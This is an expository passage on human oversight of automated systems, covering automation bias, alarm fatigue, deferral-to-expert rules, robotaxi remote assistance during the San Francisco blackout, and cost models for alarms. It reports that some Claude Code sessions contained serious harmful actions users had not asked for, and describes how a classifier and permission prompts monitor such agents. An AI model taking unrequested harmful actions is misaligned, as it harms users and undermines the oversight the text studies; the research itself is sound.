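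However, the readers did not simply follow the AI. On 14 healthy cases that it had wrongly marked, the share they correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. With the AI, they were more likely to clear cases in both groups, but the increase was larger where it had marked nothing. Similarly, people who come to rely on a monitor's alarms may look less carefully at outputs that raise none, including the errors the monitor missed.

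Training doctors to use AI does not remove the bias. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians who had each completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those whose ChatGPT suggestions contained deliberate errors did significantly worse than those with error-free suggestions.

### Alarms that people learn to ignore

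Automation bias makes people trust a wrong output, while *alarm fatigue* makes them ignore warnings. When most alarms are false, ignoring them is usually harmless, so the habit forms easily. In the earlier example of a model that errs in 1% of cases, a reviewer who always confirmed the model's output would be right after 77% of alarms without correcting any of the model's errors.

The largest recent measurements concern AI agents that write software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Unlike a monitor's alarm, this request depends on the kind of action rather than on any sign of error. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result of these requests as "approval fatigue".

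According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate alone does not prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they are willing to refuse when they read a request closely. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

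Anthropic therefore tested what people do when a prompt really is dangerous. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

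An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier let through, or about 5%, so using both would have stopped 943. Like the reviewers in the Serengeti study, the testers did worst on the cases that the automated system also got wrong.

These numbers are limited because the testers were not working on their own projects, where a mistake would have hurt them. The published comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it does not show how many safe ones each side would have blocked. Anthropic sells the product and benefits if it interrupts users less. It also reports that among real sessions flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not clearly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the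 two groups may have been doing different work.

Since August 2026, the classifier has replaced the prompts by default on most of Anthropic's subscription plans, but Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems. Users may give more attention to prompts that appear rarely and for a good reason, although the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

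### Whether to show the reviewer an answer

After an alarm, the system may have both the model's original output and an alternative prediction. Showing the reviewer one of them can speed up the review and help a reviewer who would otherwise be wrong. It can also *anchor* the reviewer, meaning that their judgement shifts towards the first answer they see.

Bondi and colleagues tested this by varying whether the message included the model's prediction and whether it included a notice of deferral. Each participant saw some photographs with and some without each of these. The table gives the share of correct answers, and its right-hand column is calculated from the published averages.

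| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No notice of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Notice of deferral | 61.9% | about 59% |

Showing the prediction lowered participants' accuracy with or without the notice. Without the notice, a right prediction raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 8.7. Participants already agreed with most of the right predictions, which limited how much showing them could raise accuracy.

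The balance depends on how often the answer on display is right. If a right answer raises the reviewer's accuracy by *g* and a wrong one lowers it by *l*, showing the answer helps only if it is right in more than

*l* / (*g* + *l*)

of the cases. For these participants, the threshold was 8.7 / 13.8, or about 63%. The model was right on only 57.7% of all the photographs that the system deferred, so its prediction was better hidden.

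The experiment showed reviewers the model's original prediction, but the same reasoning applies to showing them an alternative. On CIFAR-10, SelfChecker's alternative was right after only about 27% of alarms, so showing it would probably mislead reviewers more than it helped them. In the earlier example with two models, the second model was right after between 62% and 95% of alarms, depending on how much the models' errors overlapped, so showing its answer could well be worthwhile. The 63% threshold comes from untrained people looking for animals and will differ for other reviewers and tasks.

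An accurate AI can also help doctors who see its answer in every case. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using a version of GPT-4 among 70 physicians diagnosing written cases. Forty-three physicians answered first, and their average score rose from 75% to 82% after they saw the AI's analysis. The other 27 saw the analysis first and averaged 85%, while the AI alone averaged 87%.

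The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's answers first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference. The AI's answers were mostly right, so being drawn towards them usually helped. They would be right less often after an alarm, so this result does not show that physicians should always see them first.

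Having physicians answer before they see the AI's analysis shows how the analysis changes their answers. Their scores for diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they saw it and fell in 12. Answering first took only about a minute longer per case, 11.5 minutes instead of 10.5.

The physicians' answers may also anchor the AI. When physicians answered first, the AI received their answers along with the case. In a sample of these cases, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. If the alternative is meant to be an independent second opinion, the system should generate it before receiving the reviewer's answer.

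People do not always use a good answer when they are given one. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. Physicians scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The benefit also depends on the reviewer's experience. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a language model's list of possible diagnoses helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased lists greatly reduced the gain.

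A system can also show how much to trust an answer. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician judged six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT, and in three cases the advice contained serious, deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's overall accuracy on a medical benchmark and, for each case, a score with a red, amber or green light. The score was the average rating from three language models from different families.

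Qazi and colleagues found that physicians shown these warning lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The lights work like a monitor that sends its alarms to the reviewer along with the output. The lights would be less useful when all three rating models make the same error as ChatGPT.

A system can also show the reviewer evidence instead of an answer. When a monitor flags a handwritten digit that the model has labelled as a 5, Johnsen and colleagues' system retrieves the most similar training images that the model had wrongly labelled as 5. In their example the digit was really a 9, and the reviewer could see from the images how a 9 can be mistaken for a 5. They present this as a way to form hypotheses about an error, and the reviewer still has to decide.

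After an alarm, it is probably safest for the reviewer to answer before seeing the alternative prediction, then decide whether to change that answer. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, the radiologist Filippo Pesapane recommends that trainees answer first and calls this the easiest available protection against anchoring. Showing the alternative immediately may be better if it has been right after nearly every alarm of the same kind, especially when the reviewer has little time.

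### What a person can add

Most of these experiments understate what human review can do, because the participants had only a photograph or a written case. In practice, a doctor can examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague. A driver who cannot read a blurred sign may remember a school around the corner. This information comes from outside the input that misled the model, so reviewers can use it to correct errors that a second model would repeat.

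People can also catch errors that make no sense in context. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a trial of AMIE, a medical language model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant false statements in 6.5% of its responses. Cardiologists overseeing the model noticed most of its false statements, and together they made fewer errors overall. AMIE also corrected false statements when the cardiologists asked about them.

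Reviewed cases can also show where the model fails. Pesapane advises radiologists to write one line whenever they overrule the AI or it overrules them. After a year, the notes would show how the tool performs on that department's patients. The reviewer's decision is not always right, so a later test result is a better check where one exists.

Finally, a person can take responsibility for a decision and explain it to those it affects. Pesapane expects patients to ask whether a computer read their mammogram, and thinks a simple "yes" is not enough. But reviewers can only be accountable if they have the time and authority to decide differently. A programmer who approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones may take the blame for it without having really reviewed it.

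## When people are too few or too slow

Human review works only if someone answers before the system has to act. The system may need a decision faster than any person can make one, the person may be asleep or unconscious, the connection to a remote reviewer may fail, or too many cases may arrive at once. The system therefore needs a rule for what to do when no answer comes.

### A deadline for the driver

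A driver who has been reading while the car drives itself needs time to look up, understand the traffic and take the wheel. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured this time in a driving simulator in 2017. Their 26 drivers travelled at 70 mph (113 km/h) and took back control when the car asked. There was no emergency, so they could go at their own pace. The median time was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and about 6.1 seconds for those who had been reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

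The car covers about 190 metres in 6.1 seconds and about 800 metres in 25.7 seconds. A deadline set at the median would be too short for half of the drivers, and one long enough for the slowest would require the car to predict trouble about 800 metres ahead.

UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for cars that keep their own lane on motorways, requires the car to first ask the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts to stop by itself, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It turns on its hazard lights and slows down in its lane, aiming for a deceleration of at most 4 m/s². At 130 km/h, the highest speed the rule now covers, the car travels 361 metres during the ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at that limit.

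The driver's response is therefore useful only for problems the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway. If a collision is imminent, the rule requires the car to brake or swerve without waiting for anyone. The car must also check throughout the journey that the driver can respond, by monitoring signs such as blinking, head movements and use of the controls.

### Pilots and patients who cannot respond

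Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns. Since 2014, the US Air Force has used the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on its F-16s. It constantly compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If the pilot has not pulled up by the last moment when the system could still prevent a crash, the system rolls the wings level and climbs steeply. The pilot can override it. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

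The late trigger keeps false alarms rare. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that acted ten seconds earlier would interrupt many safe manoeuvres. By the last moment, almost any pilot who was able to pull up would have done so. Auto-GCAS can wait because its recovery takes only seconds and relies on little more than the aircraft's motion and the map. A car that needs help from a driver has to alert them much earlier, when it is less clear that anything is wrong.

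Garmin's Autoland lands a small aircraft when its pilot can no longer fly. A passenger can start it with a button, or it starts by itself when the pilot stops responding. An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the safe default is to fly it all the way to the ground. Autoland chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. It was first used in a real emergency in Colorado on December 20, 2025, after a King Air lost cabin pressure. The two pilots were conscious, and according to the aircraft's operator they chose to leave the system in control.

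Patients who don't respond to an insulin pump's alarm are usually asleep. Medtronic's MiniMed 670G adjusts the insulin dose every few minutes based on readings from a glucose sensor. If the readings become unreliable, or the dose stays at its upper or lower limit for too long, the pump prompts the patient to do a finger-prick test. Until it gets a result, it gives a fixed, cautious dose for up to 90 minutes. If there is still no result, it leaves automatic mode and returns to the doses that the patient and doctor programmed beforehand.

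A patient who sleeps through the alarm still gets insulin, but loses the automatic adjustment for the rest of the night. An alarm loud enough to wake the patient would let them restore it but would interrupt their sleep, and a patient who wakes too often may stop using automatic mode altogether.

### When the connection fails

A remote reviewer may be alert but hard to reach. In 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American developers of self-driving vehicles how they use remote staff. Most of these staff advise the car but do not steer it. The car sends information about its problem, the person answers a question or suggests a path, and the driving software either follows the suggestion or rejects it.

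According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, the companies reported average one-way transmission delays of about 100 to 300 milliseconds, and delays of up to 500 milliseconds in the worst case. The report cites research finding that a 300-millisecond delay could make remote driving dangerous, but neither research nor federal rules have set a limit for remote advice.

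Transmission accounts for only a small part of the wait for remote help. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, reported a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. In a letter to Senator Edward J. Markey's office, it said the whole exchange, including reading and answering the request, takes "a matter of seconds". A faster network would save little of that time. Remote staff respond too slowly to help avoid a sudden collision, and Waymo leaves braking and evasive steering to the car.

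Waymo, Motional and Nuro all design their cars to stop safely on their own if the connection fails completely. Markey's office objects that this assumes a car can stop safely without the advice it has just requested. The objection is strongest when the right way to stop depends on what the car has misinterpreted, as in the Cruise crash. It is weaker when the car has already stopped to request help, though a stationary car can still block the road.

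Tesla goes further than the others and lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 mph as a last resort. This could clear a blocked junction, but it depends even more on a good connection. Waymo has a tool that lets specialists move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, but by February 2026 it had used it only in training.

### The San Francisco blackout

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put many of its traffic lights out. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from remote staff before it goes, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

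In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) gave the following sequence of events:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross them without notable problems |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo begins to recall cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above normal, and answers slow down |
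| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service and speeds up the removal of cars |
| The next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Most crossings went well. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But between noon and 11 p.m. they made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Waymo pointed out that some of these cars were stuck in traffic, not stopped at dark signals. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, more than three quarters of the crossings would have involved no long stop.

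More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the remaining cars. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, counts 63 retrievals. It also describes over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that seems to be the number of stops, because only 829 Waymo cars entered the area. They averaged about two stops each.

According to SFCTA, at least three of these stopped cars hindered the emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

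Emergency workers who then tried to get the cars moved also had to wait. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing in March. The hotline depended on Waymo's staff, as the cars did, and it failed at the same time. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive to ask for the cars to be taken off the streets.

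### How a small excess becomes a long wait

A few remote workers can serve a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. A queue forms if more than 2.3% of the cars need help at once. Ordinary problems, such as a badly parked van, affect one car at a time, but a blackout affects hundreds at the same time.

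Waymo hasn't published its request rates, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, the queue stays short. At 150 a minute, only 7% more than the staff can handle, it grows by 10 cars a minute. After 28 minutes, 280 cars are waiting and a new request takes two minutes to reach the front. After 55 minutes, which is about how long Waymo took to suspend service, the wait is almost four minutes.

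Some people at first doubted that the queue was the main cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that outside experts suspected the blackout had also disrupted the mobile network, cutting the cars off from the remote centres. In its answer to the regulator, Waymo blames only the surge in requests. Its timeline fits that explanation, because the cars managed well for about five hours before the requests piled up. But a network that got worse during the afternoon could have produced a similar pattern, and the two causes could have acted together.

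Either way, the event was foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to the US road safety agency, said it was "not an edge case" because California often loses power. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent failure of the cars' software. That fairly describes the last hour before the suspension. Waymo could have withdrawn cars as soon as waiting times rose, but it let trips in progress continue so that passengers would reach their destinations.

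Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo refused to give the number of stops at a hearing on January 9, on the grounds that it was a trade secret. Waymo published the number voluntarily three weeks later.

### More independent cars or more staff

Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars send fewer requests to staff. It can now mark a region as having a blackout, and cars there use this to cross dark junctions "more decisively". An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, a Waymo manager conceded at the March hearing that "we did not perform well in that regard" and said that a line of communication would always be open during large events.

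City officials also wanted more people. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called on Waymo to expand its staff and to be able to add many more workers in an emergency. He questioned its reliance on workers in the Philippines, where about half of its remote staff are based, although a team in the United States handles collisions and contact with the police. Waymo would not say when it would increase its capacity.

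Extra staff would help with moderate surges. But a company that wanted to handle ten times the usual number of requests with people alone would have to keep about nine in ten of its staff idle on a normal day. Better software can remove a type of request. Motional told Markey that help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026, after its cars got better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

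The safety of dropping a check depends on how often the person would have changed the car's decision. If staff confirmed nearly every plan at dark signals, the check mostly added delay, but if they often stopped cars from going at the wrong moment, removing it could cause crashes. Markey had asked the seven companies how often their cars call on remote staff and how often the answer changes the car's plan. None disclosed how often staff help. Waymo replied that its cars settle the vast majority of their questions before anyone answers, which suggests that many requests are unnecessary, but it gave no figures.

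The remote check can also be wrong. Markey's report describes a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out, after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. Waymo's cars are supposed to reject unsafe advice, but this one followed it.

The main legal change in 2026 concerns the second queue. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* describes rules that require companies to respond to calls from first responders within 30 seconds and let local emergency officials issue electronic orders to keep self-driving cars out of an area. The emergency provisions took effect on July 1, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. A faster hotline helps firefighters get a car moved,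 but it doesn't speed up responses to the cars' own requests.

The cars have continued to get stuck. Campbell (2026), in *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, reported on November 18 that Waymo had paused its San Francisco service because several cars could not cope with flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. A fix for one kind of citywide event may not prepare the fleet for another, since information about power cuts does not help a car judge the depth of water.

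Cars can also fail by going ahead when they should stop. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) describes how three Waymo cars entered a closed construction area on a freeway on November 5. California then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, and Waymo paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that at the end of the month Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

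By Waymo's count, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. These failures still show the risk in making cars more decisive. A car that waits less often may block fewer junctions, but it may also drive into a work zone.

The choice becomes more pressing as the fleet grows. If Waymo still had 70 remote staff on duty, each would now serve about 64 cars. The company expects its cars to need less help per mile as they improve. That would lower the average load but may not prevent a surge in requests.

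### When a queue should change the decision

Learning-to-defer methods normally compare the model's accuracy with the reviewer's and ignore the other cases waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue to the decision. At most one question arrives in each round. A language model answers it, and the system then either keeps the answer or sends the question to human experts.

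Let *A*ₜ be 1 if the system defers in round *t* and 0 if it keeps the answer. Let *Y*ₜ be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let *B*ₜ be the backlog, the number of questions already waiting. The cost of the round is

*c*ₜ = *c*ₕ*B*ₜ + *c*ₓ*A*ₜ + *c*ₑ(1 − *A*ₜ)(1 − *Y*ₜ).

Each waiting question costs *c*ₕ per round, each new deferral costs *c*ₓ for the expert's work, and each wrong answer that the system keeps costs *c*ₑ. If the experts can finish *C*ₜ questions before the next round, the backlog becomes

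*B*ₜ₊₁ = max(0, *B*ₜ + *A*ₜ − *C*ₜ).

Suppose the model's answer has a probability *h* of being right. Keeping it costs *c*ₑ(1 − *h*) on average. Deferring it costs *M*(*b*), the marginal cost of deferral at a backlog of *b*, which includes the expert's work and all the later costs of making the queue longer. The system should defer only if *c*ₑ(1 − *h*) is greater than *M*(*b*), or in other words if

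*h* < 1 − *M*(*b*) / *c*ₑ.

This is Chow's rule with a deferral cost that rises as the queue grows. With an error cost of 10 and a marginal deferral cost of 1, the threshold is again 90%. If a long queue raises the marginal deferral cost to 6, the system should defer only answers that are less than 40% likely to be right.

In the last round, *M*(*b*) is easy to calculate because no later question can join the queue. It equals the cost of the expert's work plus *c*ₕ times the expected wait. In their main experiments, Saketos and colleagues set the cost of an error to 1, of a review to 0.25 and of waiting to 0.03 per round. The experts finished one question in 35% of rounds, and the queue had room for eight. These settings give the following thresholds for the last round:

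| Questions already waiting | Expected wait in rounds | Marginal cost of deferral | Defer if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 2 | 7.6 | 0.48 | 52% |
| 4 | 13.3 | 0.65 | 35% |
| 6 | 19.0 | 0.82 | 18% |
| 8 | Queue full | – | Never |

With six questions waiting, the system should keep an answer that has only a one-in-five chance of being right. In earlier rounds, the marginal loss also includes the delay to later questions, and the threshold never rises above 69%.

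The system first has to learn how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. The researchers measured confidence by having small language models answer each question 20 times and counting how many answers agreed. On medical exam questions, even unanimous answers were right only 79% of the time for one model and 68% for another. The best method learned the true accuracies from the experts' answers. Treating the share of agreeing answers as the chance of being right led to 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss. Taking the queue for experts into account helped only when the experts could not keep up.

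The model assumes that experts are always right, which real reviewers are not. If an expert is right with probability *α*, a deferral also carries an expected error cost of *c*ₑ(1 − *α*), and the rule becomes

*h* < *α* − *M*(*b*) / *c*ₑ.

The people who judged the deferred wildlife photographs were correct about 62% of the time. With reviewers this accurate, the threshold falls from 90% to 52% when the error cost is 10 and the marginal cost is 1. If the marginal cost is 6, the threshold falls to 2%, so the system should almost never defer.

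In the blackout, the rule supports Waymo's view that cars should ask less often when the queue is long, but it does not mean they should always go ahead. A crash at a dark junction may be far worse than a long wait. If the loss from an error is 100 instead of 10, a marginal loss of 6 gives a threshold of 94%, and a car less certain than that should still wait for a person. The model also assigns the same loss to every waiting case. In traffic, the loss per car probably rises with the number of stopped cars, because they block one another and the ambulances behind them.

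### When the available experts change

Reviewers also go off shift, get tired or lose familiarity with a task. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this situation. In each round, the system receives an input and a list of available experts. It scores every possible label and every listed expert, and normally chooses the label or expert with the highest score.

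The system then learns only whether the chosen option was right. An expert it never consults could improve without the system detecting it, so the system sometimes picks an option at random, even though this sends some cases to the wrong expert. In the experiments, the share of random choices was one half for the first 400 rounds and then 10/√*t* in round *t*, falling to about 3% by round 100,000.

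Dang and colleagues tested the method on 100,000 news stories in four categories with three simulated experts. Each expert began with perfect knowledge of two categories and guessed on the others. During the test, the experts came and went, and their knowledge shifted. One, for example, moved from the first two categories to the last two. The system still sent most stories to experts who could classify them.

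Under certain mathematical assumptions, the method's average loss per case approaches that of the best fixed rule or falls below it. That guarantee may be of little use in a short emergency, because the method needs many cases to learn from. The method also treats an expert as either available or absent, so it doesn't model a queue. During the blackout, Waymo's remote staff were available the whole time but could not answer soon enough. Saketos and colleagues model that delay, but they assume a stable pool of perfect experts.

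When no expert is available, Dang and colleagues' system has to give its own answer, however uncertain it is. That may be acceptable for news stories, but a car or an insulin pump also needs a safe default action in such cases.

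## Which response costs least

Even when a reviewer answers in time, review may cost more than the errors it prevents. To compare review with the automatic responses, an operator has to measure all their costs in the same unit.

### One scale for every response

Suppose a monitor has raised an alarm. Let *k* be the probability that the model's output is right, *s* the probability that the alternative prediction is right, and *α* the probability that a reviewer would be right. An error costs *E*, a review costs *R* in working time, and waiting for the answer costs *W*. A safe default action costs *S*, which includes lost time and any harm the action may cause.

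| Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the output | (1 − *k*)*E* |
| Use the alternative prediction | (1 − *s*)*E* |
| Take a safe default action | *S* |
| Ask a person | *R* + *W* + (1 − *α*)*E* |

The system should choose the response with the lowest expected cost. Substitution beats keeping the output whenever *s* is greater than *k*, however much an error costs. If *m* is the larger of *k* and *s*, review beats both of them when

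*R* + *W* < (*α* − *m*)*E*.

In an invented example, the output is right after 40% of alarms, the alternative after 50% and the reviewer after 90%. A review costs 3 including the wait, and a safe default action costs 8. The cheapest response then depends on how bad an error is:

| Cost of an error | Keep | Substitute | Safe default | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | **1.0** | 8 | 3.2 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 | 8 | **5** |
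| 100 | 60 | 50 | **8** | 13 |

Substituting the alternative prediction costs least when an error costs less than 7.5, review costs least between 7.5 and 50, and the safe default costs least above 50. Review costs more than the safe default above 50 because of the 10% of errors that remain after review. If the model's original output were right more often than the alternative, keeping it would replace substitution as the best response to low-cost errors.

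### The cost of the 493 alarms

SelfChecker's results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 imply 493 alarms in 10,000 images. The table is for a reviewer assumed to be right on 95% of the flagged images. Its unit of cost is one error, so *E* is 1.

| Response | Right | Wrong | Cost per alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the output | 107 | 386 | 0.78 |
| Substitute | 131 | 362 | 0.73 |
| Ask a person | about 468 | about 25 | 0.05 + the cost of a review |

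Review therefore costs less overall than substitution if one review costs less than about 0.68 times as much as one error. If a wrong label costs $10, the operator can pay up to about $6.80 per review. Review would raise the system's overall accuracy from 92.17% to about 95.8%, while Xiao and colleagues measured 92.41% with substitution. None of these responses affects the 397 errors that raised no alarm.

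Substitution is slightly better than keeping the model's output unless an error it introduces costs more than about 1.22 times (131 / 107) as much as one it corrects. The new errors could cost that much more if users have learned which of the model's errors to expect.

The reviewer's 95% accuracy is an assumption. The people who judged the deferred wildlife photographs were 62% accurate, and at that accuracy the limit on the cost of a review falls from 0.68 to 0.35 times the cost of an error.

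### How a deadline changes the answer

Now suppose that only a share *q* of the answers arrive in time, and that the system uses the alternative prediction for the rest. Asking a person first is then cheaper than immediate substitution if

*R* + *W* < *q*(*α* − *s*)*E*.

The table covers the same 493 alarms. It gives the highest total cost of review and waiting, as a fraction of the cost of an error, at which asking for human review is still worthwhile.

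| Reviewer's accuracy | All answers in time | 80% in time | 50% in time | 20% in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.14 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.11 |
| 62% | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

A fast reviewer who is right 62% of the time is worth about as much here as one who is right 95% of the time but misses half the deadlines. In the table, a late answer costs as much as a timely one because the reviewer has still done the work. If the system could withdraw a request at the deadline at no cost, the limit would stay at the value in the first column. When a queue causes the delay, the limit also falls as the backlog grows.

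Waiting can also make the eventual response less useful. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018), which deals with business processes, calls the share of a bad outcome's cost that an intervention can still avoid its "mitigation effectiveness", and notes that it often falls over time. *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) adds a cost of compensation for people affected by a needless intervention. If *p* is the probability of the bad outcome, *g* the effectiveness, *I* the cost of intervening and *C* the compensation, then intervening pays if

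*pgE* > *I* + (1 − *p*)*C*.

If an outcome has a 60% chance of happening and would cost 10, an intervention that costs 1, with compensation of 2, is worthwhile only if its effectiveness exceeds 30%. If its effectiveness starts at 100% and falls by ten points a minute, the intervention stops being worthwhile after seven minutes.

A system can sometimes avoid this loss by taking a safe default action first and asking a person afterwards, but the total cost then includes both the default action and the human review.

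### Testing responses from the same starting point

The probabilities in the cost rule are harder to measure for a robot than for a photograph. An ordinary run shows the result of only one response, and the chance of success changes with every movement. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by restarting simulated robot runs from saved points and trying different responses.

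The researchers used two models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, that turn camera images and written instructions into movements of a robot arm. In 1,562 ordinary runs, 262 of which failed, they saved the complete state of the simulator and the model every 8 or 10 steps. From a saved point, either the model continued or the arm first followed a fixed recovery script. In the script, the arm freezes, lowers and releases any object it is holding, and backs away before the model resumes control. They added small random changes to the model's movements and ran each continuation several times, for 128,340 branches in all.

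A failure counted as recoverable if a cautious estimate of the robot's chance of success was 50% or higher from at least one saved point. The robot had only the time left in the original 220-step run.

| Setting | Failures | Recoverable by continuing | Recoverable with the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT on varied tasks | 66 | 14 | 33 |
| π0.5 on varied tasks | 55 | 25 | 25 |
| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by noise | 51 | 50 | 43 |
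| OpenVLA-OFT weakened by more noise | 87 | 51 | 41 |

In the first setting, 34 of the 66 failures were recoverable by at least one of the two responses. In the weakened settings, the script made results worse. It takes 20 to 30 steps and may put down an object that the robot was about to place correctly, so it can lose a run that needed only another try.

Many alarms came too late for either response. In the first setting, failing runs could typically be recovered until step 44 when the model continued and until step 64 with the script. A monitor that tracked how long the arm had barely moved raised alarms on failing runs at step 133 on average. But the chance to recover often ended so early that alarms at random times would also have come too late in about 73% of the recoverable failures.

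### How many false alarms a robot can afford

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated the cost of a third response, stopping the run, resetting the scene and starting again. They set the cost of a reset to 1 and the cost of time so that a typical successful run costs 0.1. A failed run always needs a reset, so stopping it early saves only time. Stopping a run that would have succeeded adds a reset and a new attempt, which may fail.

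Let *p* be the share of runs that fail, *t* the share of failures that trigger an alarm, *V* the average saving from stopping one of them early, and *X* the average extra cost of a false alarm. The savings and the extra costs are equal at a false-alarm rate of

*f*₀ = (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × *tV* / *X*.

Above this rate, it is cheaper never to intervene. For OpenVLA-OFT on varied tasks, 13.7% of runs failed, and the monitor that tracked lack of movement flagged 87.9% of the failures. It stopped them 87 steps early on average, which saved about 0.09 of a reset. A false alarm cost about 1.24 resets, so the break-even rate was

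(0.137 / 0.863) × 0.879 × 0.09 / 1.24 ≈ 1.0%.

The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%. About two thirds of its alarms were true, but stopping would have been worthwhile only if about 93% had been. Using the monitor added the equivalent of 0.084 resets per completed task, an increase of about 28%.

Even an ideal detector that flags every failure at the first step would be worthwhile only if it raised few false alarms. It would save all 220 steps of a failing run, equivalent to about 0.23 of a reset, but a false alarm would lose more than five times as much. The limit on false alarms was 2.8–3.3% with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0–2.4% with π0.5, depending on when they occurred.

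These limits are so low partly because every failure in the study was a timeout that did no damage. If each failed OpenVLA-OFT run had also caused damage worth one reset, and stopping immediately had prevented it, the same calculation would allow a false-alarm rate of about 14%. A robot that might injure someone could justify far more false alarms, so the 2.0–3.3% limit should not be used as a general standard.

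The conclusion about the real monitor depended less on the value assigned to time. Using the monitor remained worse overall than never intervening when the researchers valued the time taken by a typical successful run at anywhere from 0.05 to 0.5 of a reset.

### When good detection scores mislead

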